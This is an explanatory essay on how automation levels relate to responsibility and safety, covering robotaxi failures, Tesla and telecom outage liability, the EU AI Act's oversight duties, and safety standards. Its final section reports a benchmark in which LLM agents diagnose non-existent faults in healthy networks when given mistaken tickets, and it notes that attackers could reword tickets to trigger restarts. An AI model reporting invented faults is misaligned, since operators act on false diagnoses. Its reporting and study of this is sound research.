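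Smith seems right that the definition is too weak. A car can block an ambulance and still be in a minimal risk condition, because the definition covers the risk of a crash but not the stopped car's effects on other people. A minimum requirement would need exceptions, though. The Cruise car should have stayed in the lane, and a rule that always favoured clearing the road would have made that crash no better. A workable rule might require the car to leave a live lane unless moving could hurt someone or the car physically cannot move.

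Hours after individual cars had begun having trouble, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo says it did this as officials were asking residents to stay off the streets. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. In both accounts, people made the decision to stop the fleet. J3016 covers fallback for a single car but not for a fleet.

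Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". But the two are not fully separate. The software determined when cars requested confirmation, and Waymo has since changed it so that cars take regional power cuts into account and cross dark junctions more decisively. To operate safely, a company has to plan how often its cars will request help together with how many people will be available to answer.

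### Do fleets now fail like networks?

Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, but failures in a robotaxi fleet can be correlated, with one cause affecting many cars at once.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen independently or all at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on any day. If the failures are independent, about one car stalls each day, and the chance of ten or more stalling on the same day is less than one in a million. If instead all the cars stall together on one day in every thousand, the average is still one per day, but a tow truck that was enough for the first fleet can't handle 1,000 stalled cars at once.

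The Cruise and Waymo incidents suggest that a correlated failure requires both a shared weakness and a shared trigger. All of Cruise's cars had the same flaw, but the trigger involved only one street and one pedestrian. Waymo's cars were all prone to requesting confirmation, and the blackout put a large part of the fleet in situations that called for it on the same evening.

In this respect, the blackout looks much like the two network outages. Facebook's name servers withdrew their routes, the AWS health checks removed suspect equipment and Waymo's cars waited for an answer. Each response was cautious and works when only a few units need it at a time. The AWS leases and the Waymo requests also overwhelmed systems that had ample capacity on a normal day. Facebook and Waymo both had to restore service in stages to avoid a second jam.

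The comparison has limits, because a fleet has no single cable whose loss stops every car. When Facebook's backbone went down, sites with nothing wrong with them became useless within moments. Waymo's cars still had their own sensors and brakes, and they made thousands of crossings during the blackout. Most of the stalled cars needed no tow. The jam did spread from car to car to some extent. Smith observed from the images that some robotaxis were blocking others, and he suggests that assistants who treat each car separately may struggle to untangle them.

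Fleets therefore fail more like networks when the failure is a loss of service, such as cars stopping and blocking the road. Their crashes still happen one at a time, as in the Cruise case, although a shared flaw could cause many crashes if its trigger were more common. This conclusion rests on one large blackout and one crash, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, concedes that the city's records can't fully show how the blackout affected emergency response.

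After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much equipment its automatic checks can remove from service when they trigger a switch to another location. A robotaxi company could similarly limit how many of its cars may wait for an answer in one district. Above that limit, the other cars would automatically stop accepting trips and park before reaching the next dark junction.

Waymo has described different changes: better information about power cuts, a system for prioritising problems and more capacity to add staff during major incidents. These should reduce the number of requests and shorten the queue. They would help much less if the power cut also took down the mobile network. Smith points out that the cars could then receive no remote assistance, and says he has not asked Waymo whether it has backup communications. Base station batteries typically last only hours, so in a long blackout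 the robotaxis could lose remote assistance while the telecom operator's engineers were losing the ability to monitor the network.

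## Who answers for the outcome

A person or company can be responsible for an outcome in at least three senses, and a level of automation covers only the first. They have an assigned task if the system's design relies on them to do it. They have a legal duty if the law requires something of them, whatever the designers intended. They are liable if they have to pay compensation or accept a penalty after harm occurs.

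Suppose the user of a Level 3 car sleeps through a request to take over, and the car hits a van. At Level 3, taking over when asked is the user's job. The country's traffic code determines whether she broke the law. She, her insurer or the manufacturer may have to pay for the van, depending on other laws and on evidence such as whether the request was loud enough to wake her.

J3016 has no legal force of its own. SAE International calls its use "entirely voluntary", and the free summary of the first edition described the levels as "technical rather than legal". A legislature can use the SAE levels in its laws, but the main UN, German and British rules define their own categories, which only partly match SAE's.

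### Traffic laws with their own categories

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway while the driver does something else. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amendment has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The regulation applies in Japan and the EU, among other places, but not in the United States.

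Under Regulation 157, the car must check that the driver is in her seat and available. If she ignores a request to take over, the car must start a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. For motorway systems, the regulation therefore closes the gap that Inagaki and Sheridan found in SAE's definition of Level 3.

The car must also record when the system was on, when it alerted the driver to take over, and when the driver did so. Without such a record, the driver and the manufacturer could each claim that the other had been driving at the moment of a crash.

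Germany has two sets of rules in force. A 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allowed "highly" and "fully" automated driving, terms BASt had used earlier, with a driver in the seat. The driver may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system signals her to or when it should be obvious that it can no longer handle the driving. She is still legally the driver while the system is on.

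Another amendment, in force since July 2021, allows vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas. It requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops in a safe state and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve or reject. The supervisor doesn't steer and doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. Wendling's car behind the double-parked vehicle would need the supervisor's approval to cross the double yellow line.

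Under a different rule for compensation, the vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it, is liable for injuries even without being at fault. A victim can therefore claim from the keeper without first proving whether the supervisor, the software or a sensor was to blame. If an automated system caused the crash, the law doubles the usual cap on this liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries.

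The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the duties differently. The government must authorise a feature before anyone can use it as self-driving. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how the vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who may have to take over is the "user-in-charge". While the feature is driving, she is immune from offences arising from how the vehicle is driven, such as speeding. She keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance, and loses the immunity if she doesn't take over within the time a valid request allows.

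If the vehicle doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee its journeys. SAE's Level 4 includes both arrangements. A motorway feature that can park the vehicle by itself, but normally returns control at the exit, would probably have a user-in-charge, while a robotaxi would have an operator. Under British law, knowing that a vehicle is at Level 4 is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone in it has a duty to take over.

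The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but its main provisions depend on further regulations. In 2025 the government set a target of full implementation in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until the authorisation scheme is running, the immunity does not apply, and a person using a driver-assistance feature on a British road remains responsible for the driving.

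### A verdict against Tesla at Level 2

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, so he was supposed to watch the road.

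Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable. Parameter's *Tesla TSLA stock federal judge upholds 243m Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury assigned 33% of the liability to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make inattention possible.

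Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. From these figures, the total compensation was about:

$42.6 million ÷ 0.33 ≈ $129 million

The jury added $200 million of the $243 million that Tesla was ordered to pay as punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company's conduct rather than cover a loss. The total is therefore a poor guide to how the jury divided the blame for the crash. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

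In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief on Tesla's side (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict expands product liability by imposing a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard.

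The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal may change it. But it weakens an incentive for manufacturers to label a very capable feature Level 2, because even with that label, a jury can consider whether the manufacturer's design and marketing encouraged the driver to look away.

### Manufacturers' promises at Level 3

At Level 3, some manufacturers have offered to accept liability without a court requiring it. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In 2022, Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, its Level 3 feature for motorway traffic, and said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused.

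Such promises are narrower than they sound. They help a user who was doing what the system required of her when it made a mistake, but they don't obviously help one who slept through a request to take over, since the company can say that she failed to perform the fallback. They also add little in countries where the law already makes manufacturers pay for defective products, although a company that has made a public promise will find it harder to spend years fighting a claim.

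Few drivers can now buy a car with a Level 3 system. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class. The company has since put more emphasis on a Level 2 system for city streets. But China approved its first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, in December 2025, and General Motors plans to sell an "eyes-off" feature from 2028.

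### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for the failure of an automated system often falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks a human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way and protect the technology and the company behind it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

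1. Control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and an operator.
2. The operator is the most visible of these when something goes wrong, and the law and the public are used to looking for a person at the controls.
3. She may therefore receive most of the blame, even if she had little real control over what happened.

Elish's main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the pattern. Investigators criticized Uber, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the woman in the driver's seat with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

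A defender of the prosecution could reply that she was not a scapegoat, because she had neglected her one job. If companies' mistakes excused operators in such cases, the duty to watch would mean very little. The Benavides verdict also shows that blame can extend beyond the person at the controls, since the jury held both the driver and the manufacturer responsible.

This reply works for Tempe, but it doesn't refute Elish's argument, because a person can deserve some blame and still receive too much. Whether a person deserves blame depends largely on whether she had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. McGee could have looked up. An engineer who has two minutes for a check that needs half an hour is much less able to catch a mistake, and her approval may do more to establish who is to blame than to prevent an outage.

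### AT&T and the employee who made the change

Telecom law places the main duties on the operator, the company that provides the service. Many of these duties concern results, such as whether an emergency call gets through. Staff and suppliers may also face consequences, but the regulator holds the operator responsible first.

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, during routine maintenance, an AT&T employee added equipment to the live network that another employee had misconfigured. Three minutes later, the error triggered an automatic "protect mode", which disconnected every phone from voice and 5G data services to stop the problem from spreading. The outage lasted at least 12 hours, blocked more than 92 million calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911, the American emergency number. These figures come from *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024),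 published by the FCC, the American telecom regulator.

Engineers needed about two hours to undo the change. By then, all the phones were trying to register again at once, which overloaded the registration systems. AT&T had designed the network to disconnect everyone in an emergency but had not prepared for the surge of reconnections that would follow.

People made the first mistakes, and automation then turned a local error into a national outage. The FCC found that the causes were "all attributable to AT&T Mobility", rather than dividing the blame between the people and the automation. Those causes included the missing peer review, the poor testing, the lack of controls in neighbouring equipment and the overloaded registration systems. The FCC also noted that AT&T's controls had let the second employee load a change that nobody had approved.

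The report referred the February 2024 outage to the FCC's enforcement staff for possible breaches of FCC rules. In August 2024, AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 to settle a case over an earlier and much smaller outage. The February outage had not yet led to a penalty at that point, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*.

The smaller outage better illustrates the role of suppliers. On 22 August 2023, a technician working for an AT&T contractor accidentally disabled part of the network during a test, and AT&T's system did not automatically adjust. The Star's *AT&T to pay $950,000 to resolve investigation into 911 outage* (2024) reports that more than 400 emergency calls failed in 74 minutes. The test was not part of planned maintenance, so it did not receive the strict technical review that planned maintenance does.

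The FCC investigated whether AT&T had failed to deliver the calls and to notify the emergency call centres in time. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024), AT&T settled the case by agreeing to pay the penalty and follow a three-year compliance plan. The penalty was less than $2,400 per failed call. A contractor's employee made the error and an automatic system failed to compensate for it, but the FCC settled with AT&T.

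A later notice, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), reminds operators to make sure that contractors and suppliers' staff follow the written procedure for the work, which should state how much oversight the work needs. This is only a recommended practice, although all the practices in the notice had existed for almost a decade or more.

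The FCC's power to punish operators has since become less certain. In 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's initial penalty orders are not binding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine* (2026). The case concerned the sale of customers' location data, not an outage. But if an operator can refuse to pay until a court orders it, the FCC will probably rely more on settlements or be prepared to sue.

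### Optus and its supplier

At 12:30 a.m. on 18 September 2025, a routine firewall upgrade began in the network of Optus, an Australian telecom operator. The work shut down equipment without first redirecting the calls that passed through it. According to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*, most ordinary calls still connected, but many calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, did not.

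The fault lasted almost 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that about three quarters of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed. Early accounts linked the outage to up to four deaths, but Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* later put the number at two.

Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced public-sector executive, and published it in December 2025. The review found that Optus gave the wrong instructions to Nokia, the supplier carrying out the upgrade, and that Nokia then selected and approved the wrong method, according to RNZ (2025). Some engineers had also missed the meetings where they were supposed to assess the effects of the work.

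Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review, criticizes the review for listing ten mistakes by engineers rather than following the technology industry's practice of blameless reviews. Blameless reviews are meant to find out why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time, and they avoid blame because people tend to hide information that could cost them their jobs. On the day the review came out, Optus's chairman promised financial penalties for accountable staff and dismissal "in appropriate cases".

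Elish's argument applies here too, but the engineers did not end up shielding the company from the regulator. On 30 July 2026, the Australian Communications and Media Authority took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of two duties: to give callers access to the emergency service, and to carry their calls to the point where the emergency service receives them. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach:

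1,005 × A$250,000 = A$251.25 million

The court has not yet decided whether Optus broke the law, and it could impose far less than the maximum penalty. Optus (2026) said it was reviewing the allegations and could not estimate the penalty. Subsidiaries of its parent company had already paid more than A$12 million over emergency-call failures in November 2023, and ACMA said it went to court partly because such failures had happened again.

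ACMA brought the case against Optus Mobile, not Nokia. Under Australian rules, carriers and service providers must ensure that emergency calls get through at all times, and they keep that duty even when a supplier makes a mistake. Optus may try to recover some of its losses from Nokia, but that would be a contract dispute between the two companies.

The Australian Senate also opened an inquiry in October 2025. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025), its terms cover Optus's conduct, the government's role in safeguarding the emergency system, and "camp-on" arrangements, which let a phone make an emergency call through another operator's network. An emergency system that depends on several operators, phone makers and a government can fail in ways that no single company controls, but this hasn't reduced each operator's duty to carry its own customers' calls.

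### When a vendor's AI agent makes the change

Suppose a telecom operator buys an AI agent from a vendor to plan and install firewall upgrades. The agent chooses a procedure that doesn't redirect emergency calls, and nobody reviews it because the operator runs these upgrades at Level 4. In Australia, the regulator would probably first ask whether the operator had carried the calls, as it did with Optus. The agent can't be fined or sued, because it isn't a legal person.

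The operator could then try to recover its losses from the vendor, but supply contracts often limit how much a vendor has to pay. If the agent costs A$5 million a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the operator would bear A$95 million of a A$100 million penalty, even if the vendor's software was the only cause. Some contracts or courts may prevent an operator from passing on a regulator's penalty at all.

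This arrangement benefits the public because a person whose emergency call failed doesn't have to find out which of several suppliers wrote the software, and the operator can't respond to the regulator by blaming a vendor. The operator also chose the agent and decided which commands it could issue without approval.

The drawback is that the vendor may know more about the agent's weaknesses than the operator does, and has less to lose. An operator can ask a contractor's engineer why she chose a procedure, but may be unable to find out why an agent chose one, particularly if the vendor updated the underlying model a week earlier and kept no copy of the old one. It is sensible to settle this before buying. The contract could require the vendor to announce updates, record the agent's inputs and actions, and accept a larger share of the losses when the vendor's change causes the failure.

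An agent can also remove a check that depended on having two people. At AT&T, one employee configured the equipment and another loaded the change, and a review between those steps should have caught the error. Since then, AT&T has blocked maintenance work until someone confirms that the required peer review was done. An agent that did both steps would either have to wait for the same confirmation or be exempt from it. If the operator exempts the agent, a regulator can ask who approved the exemption and what replaced the review.

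The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person injured because a defective agent blocked an emergency call might also be able to claim compensation from the agent's manufacturer under the directive, though she would have to show that the defect caused her injury. The operator can't use the directive to claim for its own lost business or fines.

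### The EU AI Act and critical digital infrastructure

The EU's AI Act puts some duties directly on the vendor. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include public telecom networks, data centres and cloud services.

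AI is therefore not high-risk just because it is part of an important network. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre as an example, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

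It is unclear whether an agent that repairs mobile networks would count as high-risk. The Optus outage shows that a routing error can endanger people who need an ambulance, but a vendor could argue that the agent runs the network and doesn't protect anyone's safety. The case for high-risk status would be strongest for an agent whose stated purpose is to keep emergency calls working, and weakest for one that only suggests how to save electricity.

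For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse what it has produced;
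- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a safe state.

The vendor must build most of this into the system or specify measures for the operator to take. The operator, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become responsible for the vendor's duties.

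Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its "level of autonomy" and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. "Level of autonomy" here refers to how independently the system acts, and the Act doesn't mention TM Forum's scale. A system that chooses and installs a change within seconds might satisfy the article if it has strict limits and a reliable way to stop it. However, a stop button is hard to specify for a network, because stopping an agent halfway through a change may leave the network in an unsafe state.

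These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include critical digital infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

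An operator can't work out its duties under the Act from a TM Forum assessment. A Level 4 system that switches off idle carriers may fall outside the high-risk category if its failure would only waste electricity. A Level 2 system that recommends how to route emergency calls could fall inside it, even though an engineer makes every decision. If the engineer follows a bad recommendation and the calls fail, the regulator will still expect the operator to explain the failure.

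## What a level leaves out about safety

After a failed emergency call, a regulator will want to know how often the system makes mistakes, what the operator did to contain them, and whether anybody tested the latest version. The operator can't answer any of this from the system's level. Both scales grade who does the work, and neither covers the following six points:

| Omission | In a car | In a network |
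|---|---|---|
| How often the system errs | Hours of driving between dangerous mistakes | Share of changes that fail |
| How bad an error can be | A scraped bumper or a death | A slow video or a failed emergency call |
| How far an error spreads | One car, or every car with the same software | One cell, or the whole country |
| What evidence supports the system | Test drives, simulations, crash records | Laboratory tests, records of past changes |
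| How it withstands attack | Somebody deceives a sensor | Somebody sends false alarms or tickets |
| What happens after an update | New software may brake later than the old | A new model may choose different repairs |

TM Forum's framework has a separate set of key effectiveness indicators, which measure the business value and effectiveness of automating a scenario. But a poor result on them wouldn't lower a network's score on the published questionnaires.

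### Ten thousand changes a year

Suppose the automated systems in a network make 10,000 changes a year, and one failed change in a hundred spreads across the whole network. If 99.9% of changes succeed, the operator can expect one wide outage a decade:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failed changes a year

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 wide outages a year

Suppose a network's systems make 10,000 changes a year without human help, and 99% succeed. The other 100 fail, and one of them causes a wide outage. A second network with a different success rate would be at the same level if its systems did the same work without help.

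The success rate is only one of three numbers that matter:

| Changes a year | Success rate | Failures that spread | Wide outages on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 100 | One a decade |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 100 | One a year |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | One a decade |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 100 | One a year |

The operator in the third row contains its failures better, which helps as much as making a tenth as many mistakes. The last row shows a risk that automation itself creates. Once changes take almost no effort, an operator may make so many more of them that a success rate that used to be good enough now allows too many failures.

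It would take the operator a long time to find out which row it was in. Even with an average of one wide outage a year, about 37% of years would have none. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 100,000 causes a wide outage, which is the rate in the first row, the operator would have to make about 300,000 changes without one:

3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000

At 10,000 changes a year, that takes 30 years, and the software would be unrecognisable by then. The calculation also assumes that the changes are alike, which they weren't at Rogers. An operator therefore needs both a clean record and reasons to believe that a failure would stay small.

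### How car makers argue that a car is safe

Car makers have a similar problem, because fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. Several standards address it, all separate from the SAE levels.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or none if ordinary quality control is enough. At D, the strictest, the target is for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard to occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

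The driver's ability to keep control depends on the level of automation. Suppose a computer fault could stop the traffic-jam feature from braking, and the resulting crash could kill someone. If the driver has to watch the road, engineers may judge that she would normally brake herself and rate the fault ASIL C. If she may be watching a film, they can't count on her to brake, so they rate the same fault ASIL D. An SAE level is therefore a useful input to a safety analysis, but not the only one.

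ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A working camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from bright sky, or a driver may misuse a feature in a way its designers should have foreseen. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the number of hazardous ones. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet are the hardest to deal with. The Cruise car's error about the side collision probably falls within the standard's scope, since its software misclassified the crash without any part having failed.

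UL 4600, a standard published in 2020, requires an overall safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon led the writing of the standard.

One small part of a safety case might go as follows. The manufacturer claims that the traffic-jam feature will stop for any stationary object in its lane at up to 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs:

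16.67 × 0.5 + 16.67² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 31.5 metres

Suppose tests show that the sensors detect such objects from 50 metres away in dry weather but only from 25 metres in heavy rain. The claim is then false in heavy rain. The manufacturer can improve the sensors, exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, or limit the car to 50 km/h in heavy rain, since it needs about 23 metres to stop at that speed. The feature is at Level 3 throughout, from before the tests until after the fix.

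UL 4600 sets no pass mark for how well a vehicle drives, so it can be used for very different designs. But it depends heavily on whoever reviews the safety case, because a company can write a coherent argument that contains a false assumption.

### The UN's global rules

The UN's new rules for automated driving centre on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 and also amended about ninety existing regulations, partly to allow for cars without traditional controls.

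The rules come in two forms because countries belong to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which includes the EU, Japan and South Korea, the rules are a binding UN Regulation, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, the rules are a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

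The binding version is not yet in force. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), draft Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the agreement has 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of them voted in favour.

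The draft UN rules on automated driving apply from SAE Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must present a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, for review by an approval authority or a designated assessor. It must also run a safety management system, provide for cybersecurity and software updates, monitor its cars on the road, and report significant safety events.

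These duties bear on all six omissions, but they don't give buyers a number to compare. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft says, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but gives no permitted rate. Regulators chose this deliberately. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Results from a fixed test would be easier to compare, but manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it.

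The human benchmark is also loosely defined. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do, without presuming any approach better than another. Two manufacturers could then judge their cars against quite different ideas of a competent and careful driver. The motoring federation FIA seems right to caution in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules begin an evolving framework and don't definitively validate the technology.

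### Two labels for one train

Railways already grade automation and safety separately. The grade of automation, which runs from 0 to 4 in the standard IEC 62290, describes who operates the train. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab watches the track and can take over. At grade 3, an attendant is on board but no driver is in the cab. At grade 4, the train can run with no staff on board.

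A safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, applies to a single safety function and limits how often that function may fail dangerously. At level 4, the function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours of continuous operation, which is more than 11,000 years.

On a grade 2 metro, one system typically drives the train and another protects it. The driving system accelerates, brakes and stops at the platform. The protection system calculates the highest safe speed at each point and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. Protection usually has to meet safety integrity level 4. The driving system can often meet a lower level, because the protection system will stop the train if it goes too fast. A grade 1 train with a human driver may have the same protection, so a train's grade of automation doesn't determine the safety integrity level of its protection system, or vice versa.

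A network operator could copy this arrangement by letting an AI agent choose repairs and using a much simpler program to block any repair that breaks a fixed limit. Engineers can test the simpler program thoroughly. With this check in place, the agent could be wrong fairly often without causing a wide outage.

The comparison is limited because a train protection system can nearly always reduce danger by braking, while a network has no equivalent action. The strict numerical limits also work best for equipment whose failure rates engineers can estimate, and nobody has a comparable figure for a language model faced with a fault it has never encountered.

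### What networks have instead

Telecom operators have their own ways of preventing and limiting outages, and some of them are very good. A common target for critical equipment is 99.999% availability, known as "five nines", which allows about 5.26 minutes of downtime a year. By that standard, the 26-hour Rogers outage used up almost 300 years of downtime:

1,560 minutes ÷ 5.26 ≈ 297 years

Unlike a level of autonomy, an availability target limits the harm to a network's customers. But like the average failure rate of a robotaxi fleet, it doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Simultaneous failures are worse for customers because they can't borrow a neighbour's phone.

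In configuration verification, a program works out where every router would send each kind of traffic after a proposed change, and compares the result with rules such as "emergency calls always have a route". This covers every case in the model, while an ordinary test tries only some of them. However, someone has to think of each rule and write it down. The model usually leaves out software bugs and overloaded equipment, and the checking program can have bugs too, as Facebook's audit tool did.

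In a staged rollout, an operator makes a change on a few sites, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If it starts with 1% of its base stations and stops at the first sign of trouble, a bad change affects only that 1%. Limiting the damage this way is much harder in the core network, where one change can affect every customer at once, or when faults take a week to appear.

Operators can also test changes in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. TM Forum's 2024 guide includes case studies of China Mobile using one to optimise its network and China Telecom using online simulation to reduce failures. The copy has to match the network closely. If a crew has replaced a link and the twin still contains the old one, a change that works in the simulation may fail on the real network.

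For the AI itself, several telecom bodies have published guidance:

- ETSI issued a specification in April 2025 with baseline security requirements for AI systems, which deals with attacks.
- 3GPP's TS 28.105 describes how to manage machine-learning models in a mobile network, including trying them out in an emulated one before they affect customers. This helps with updates.
- The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, launched a roadmap in September 2024 with which operators can assess how responsibly they use AI.

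These three fill some of the gaps, but an operator could follow them all and still not know how often its repair agent restarts the wrong base station. TM Forum's table of levels doesn't require any of them. Network operators therefore have many of the parts of a safety case, such as test results, limits and monitoring, but no general requirement to assemble them into one argument for somebody else to check.

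### AI agents on test networks

How often an AI agent makes mistakes now matters in practice. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) notes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta have begun using systems based on large language models to help run their networks. Researchers have tested similar agents on emulated networks, where software imitates real routers and mistakes don't affect customers.

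The agents seem to be good at finding faults that exist. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 200 trouble tickets for eight networks of 4 to 32 devices. Eighty of the tickets accurately described the symptoms of a real fault, and all three agents scored close to the maximum on these. When a ticket blamed the wrong device or the wrong cause, their accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

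The agents did much worse when nothing was wrong. In 72 cases, the ticket reported a fault but the network was healthy. One ticket, for example, was about a gateway that supposedly kept dropping out, although it answered every test message. The agents tended to keep looking until they found a harmless oddity to call the cause. SADE, an agent built for network troubleshooting, diagnosed a fault in 24% of healthy networks, and the general-purpose agent Claude Code did so in 11%.

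Suppose an operator receives 100 tickets a night and 40 of them are mistaken. With SADE's error rate, it would get about ten diagnoses of faults that don't exist:

40 × 0.24 = 9.6

At Claude Code's rate, the operator would get between four and five false diagnoses. At Level 2, an engineer would see each proposed repair and could reject it, while at Level 4 the system might restart ten working sites. Replacing one agent with the other could more than double the number of false diagnoses, or cut it by more than half, without changing the level.

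Tseng and colleagues also rewrote each false ticket in five styles, from an apologetic novice to an angry customer certain of the cause. The style alone changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points. How confident the customer sounded made little difference, but the agent made more mistakes on tickets with few details it could check, such as addresses and device names. The false tickets represented honest errors by imaginary customers. The benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker could get a working link restarted by trying many wordings until one worked.

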